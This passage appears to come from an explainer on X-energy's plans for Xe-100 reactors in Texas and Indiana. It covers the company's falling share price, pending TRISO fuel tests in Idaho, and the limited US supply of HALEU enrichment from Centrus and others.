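TX-2 also needs money, which has become more expensive for X-energy to raise by selling shares. The share price fell below $9 in early December, from $23 at the offering in April, even though the British government had just put Hartlepool first in its new program for advanced reactors. That status opens talks on financing but comes with no guarantees. At $9 a share, raising $500 million would mean issuing about 56 million new shares, compared with 22 million at the offering price.

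### The fuel tests in Idaho

X-energy's pebbles have not yet completed the kind of tests that the government ran on its own TRISO fuel. Some are now in the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, in work that X-energy describes as a collaboration with the NRC.

The furnace tests come after irradiation, and the NRC will need the results of both for the Texas operating license. Bad results could force X-energy to run the reactors cooler or at lower power, which would raise the price per MWh.

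Even good results would not cover fuel made at TX-1. TX-1 had no fuel-making equipment in September 2026, so the pebbles in Idaho came from a smaller line. Scaling up a coating process can introduce faults that small batches don't have, so X-energy will have to sample TX-1's output carefully to show that it matches the tested fuel. Indiana would benefit from being third in line, since TX-1 should have made several years' worth of pebbles before AEP's reactors needed any.

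### Who will enrich the uranium

The United States makes very little HALEU. Centrus Energy produces it with 16 centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, which it has run mainly under a Department of Energy contract that called for about 900 kg of uranium hexafluoride a year. About a third of that weight is fluorine, but Centrus enriches the uranium to nearly 20%, so a fuel maker could dilute it to stretch the supply. With or without dilution, the 16 machines could provide between a tenth and a sixth of what twelve Xe-100s use. At the same rate per machine, fueling the Indiana plant would take roughly 100 to 150 centrifuges, and they would need uranium already enriched to about 5%.

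The government's role is shrinking. Centrus (2026) reported in November that the department had told the company it does not currently intend to extend the contract further, and that the department's proposed 2027 budget includes no money to run the machines. Centrus is already using them to enrich HALEU for commercial customers instead. This frees some supply for companies like X-energy, but customers must now cover the cost.

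Centrus is expanding and has shipped its first new centrifuges from its Oak Ridge factory to Piketon, ahead of its year-end target. In August 2026 X-energy announced long-term HALEU enrichment agreements with Centrus and with General Matter, a young company that plans to enrich uranium at Paducah, Kentucky. Sell said the two agreements "meaningfully de-risk a substantial portion" of the reactors X-energy hopes to deploy. X-energy gave no quantities, prices or delivery dates, so it is hard to know how many reactors the agreements would cover.

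The agreements are also for enrichment services, which normally means the customer supplies the uranium and pays for the separation. Somebody would still have to buy Indiana's 180 tonnes of natural uranium a year and have it converted to gas. Of Centrus's $6.2 billion in orders for enriched uranium, $5.4 billion is contingent and supports capacity that the company has yet to build. Enrichers want firm customers before they build, while utilities want a secure fuel supply before they order reactors.

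HALEU is hard to buy abroad. Russia was long the only commercial source, and a 2024 law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers only until the end of 2027. The Department of Energy has given TRISO-X a first allocation from the government's supply, which could help start the Texas plant, but twelve reactors in Indiana would need HALEU every year for decades.

In the best-case schedule, the first pebbles would have to reach Sullivan County in late 2034. If making and shipping them takes a year, the enriched uranium would have to be in Oak Ridge by late 2033, about four years after the owner commits to build. Centrus could probably add centrifuges to a plant that already runs in that time. A supplier that waited for AEP's decision before starting to build its plant would have much less time to spare.
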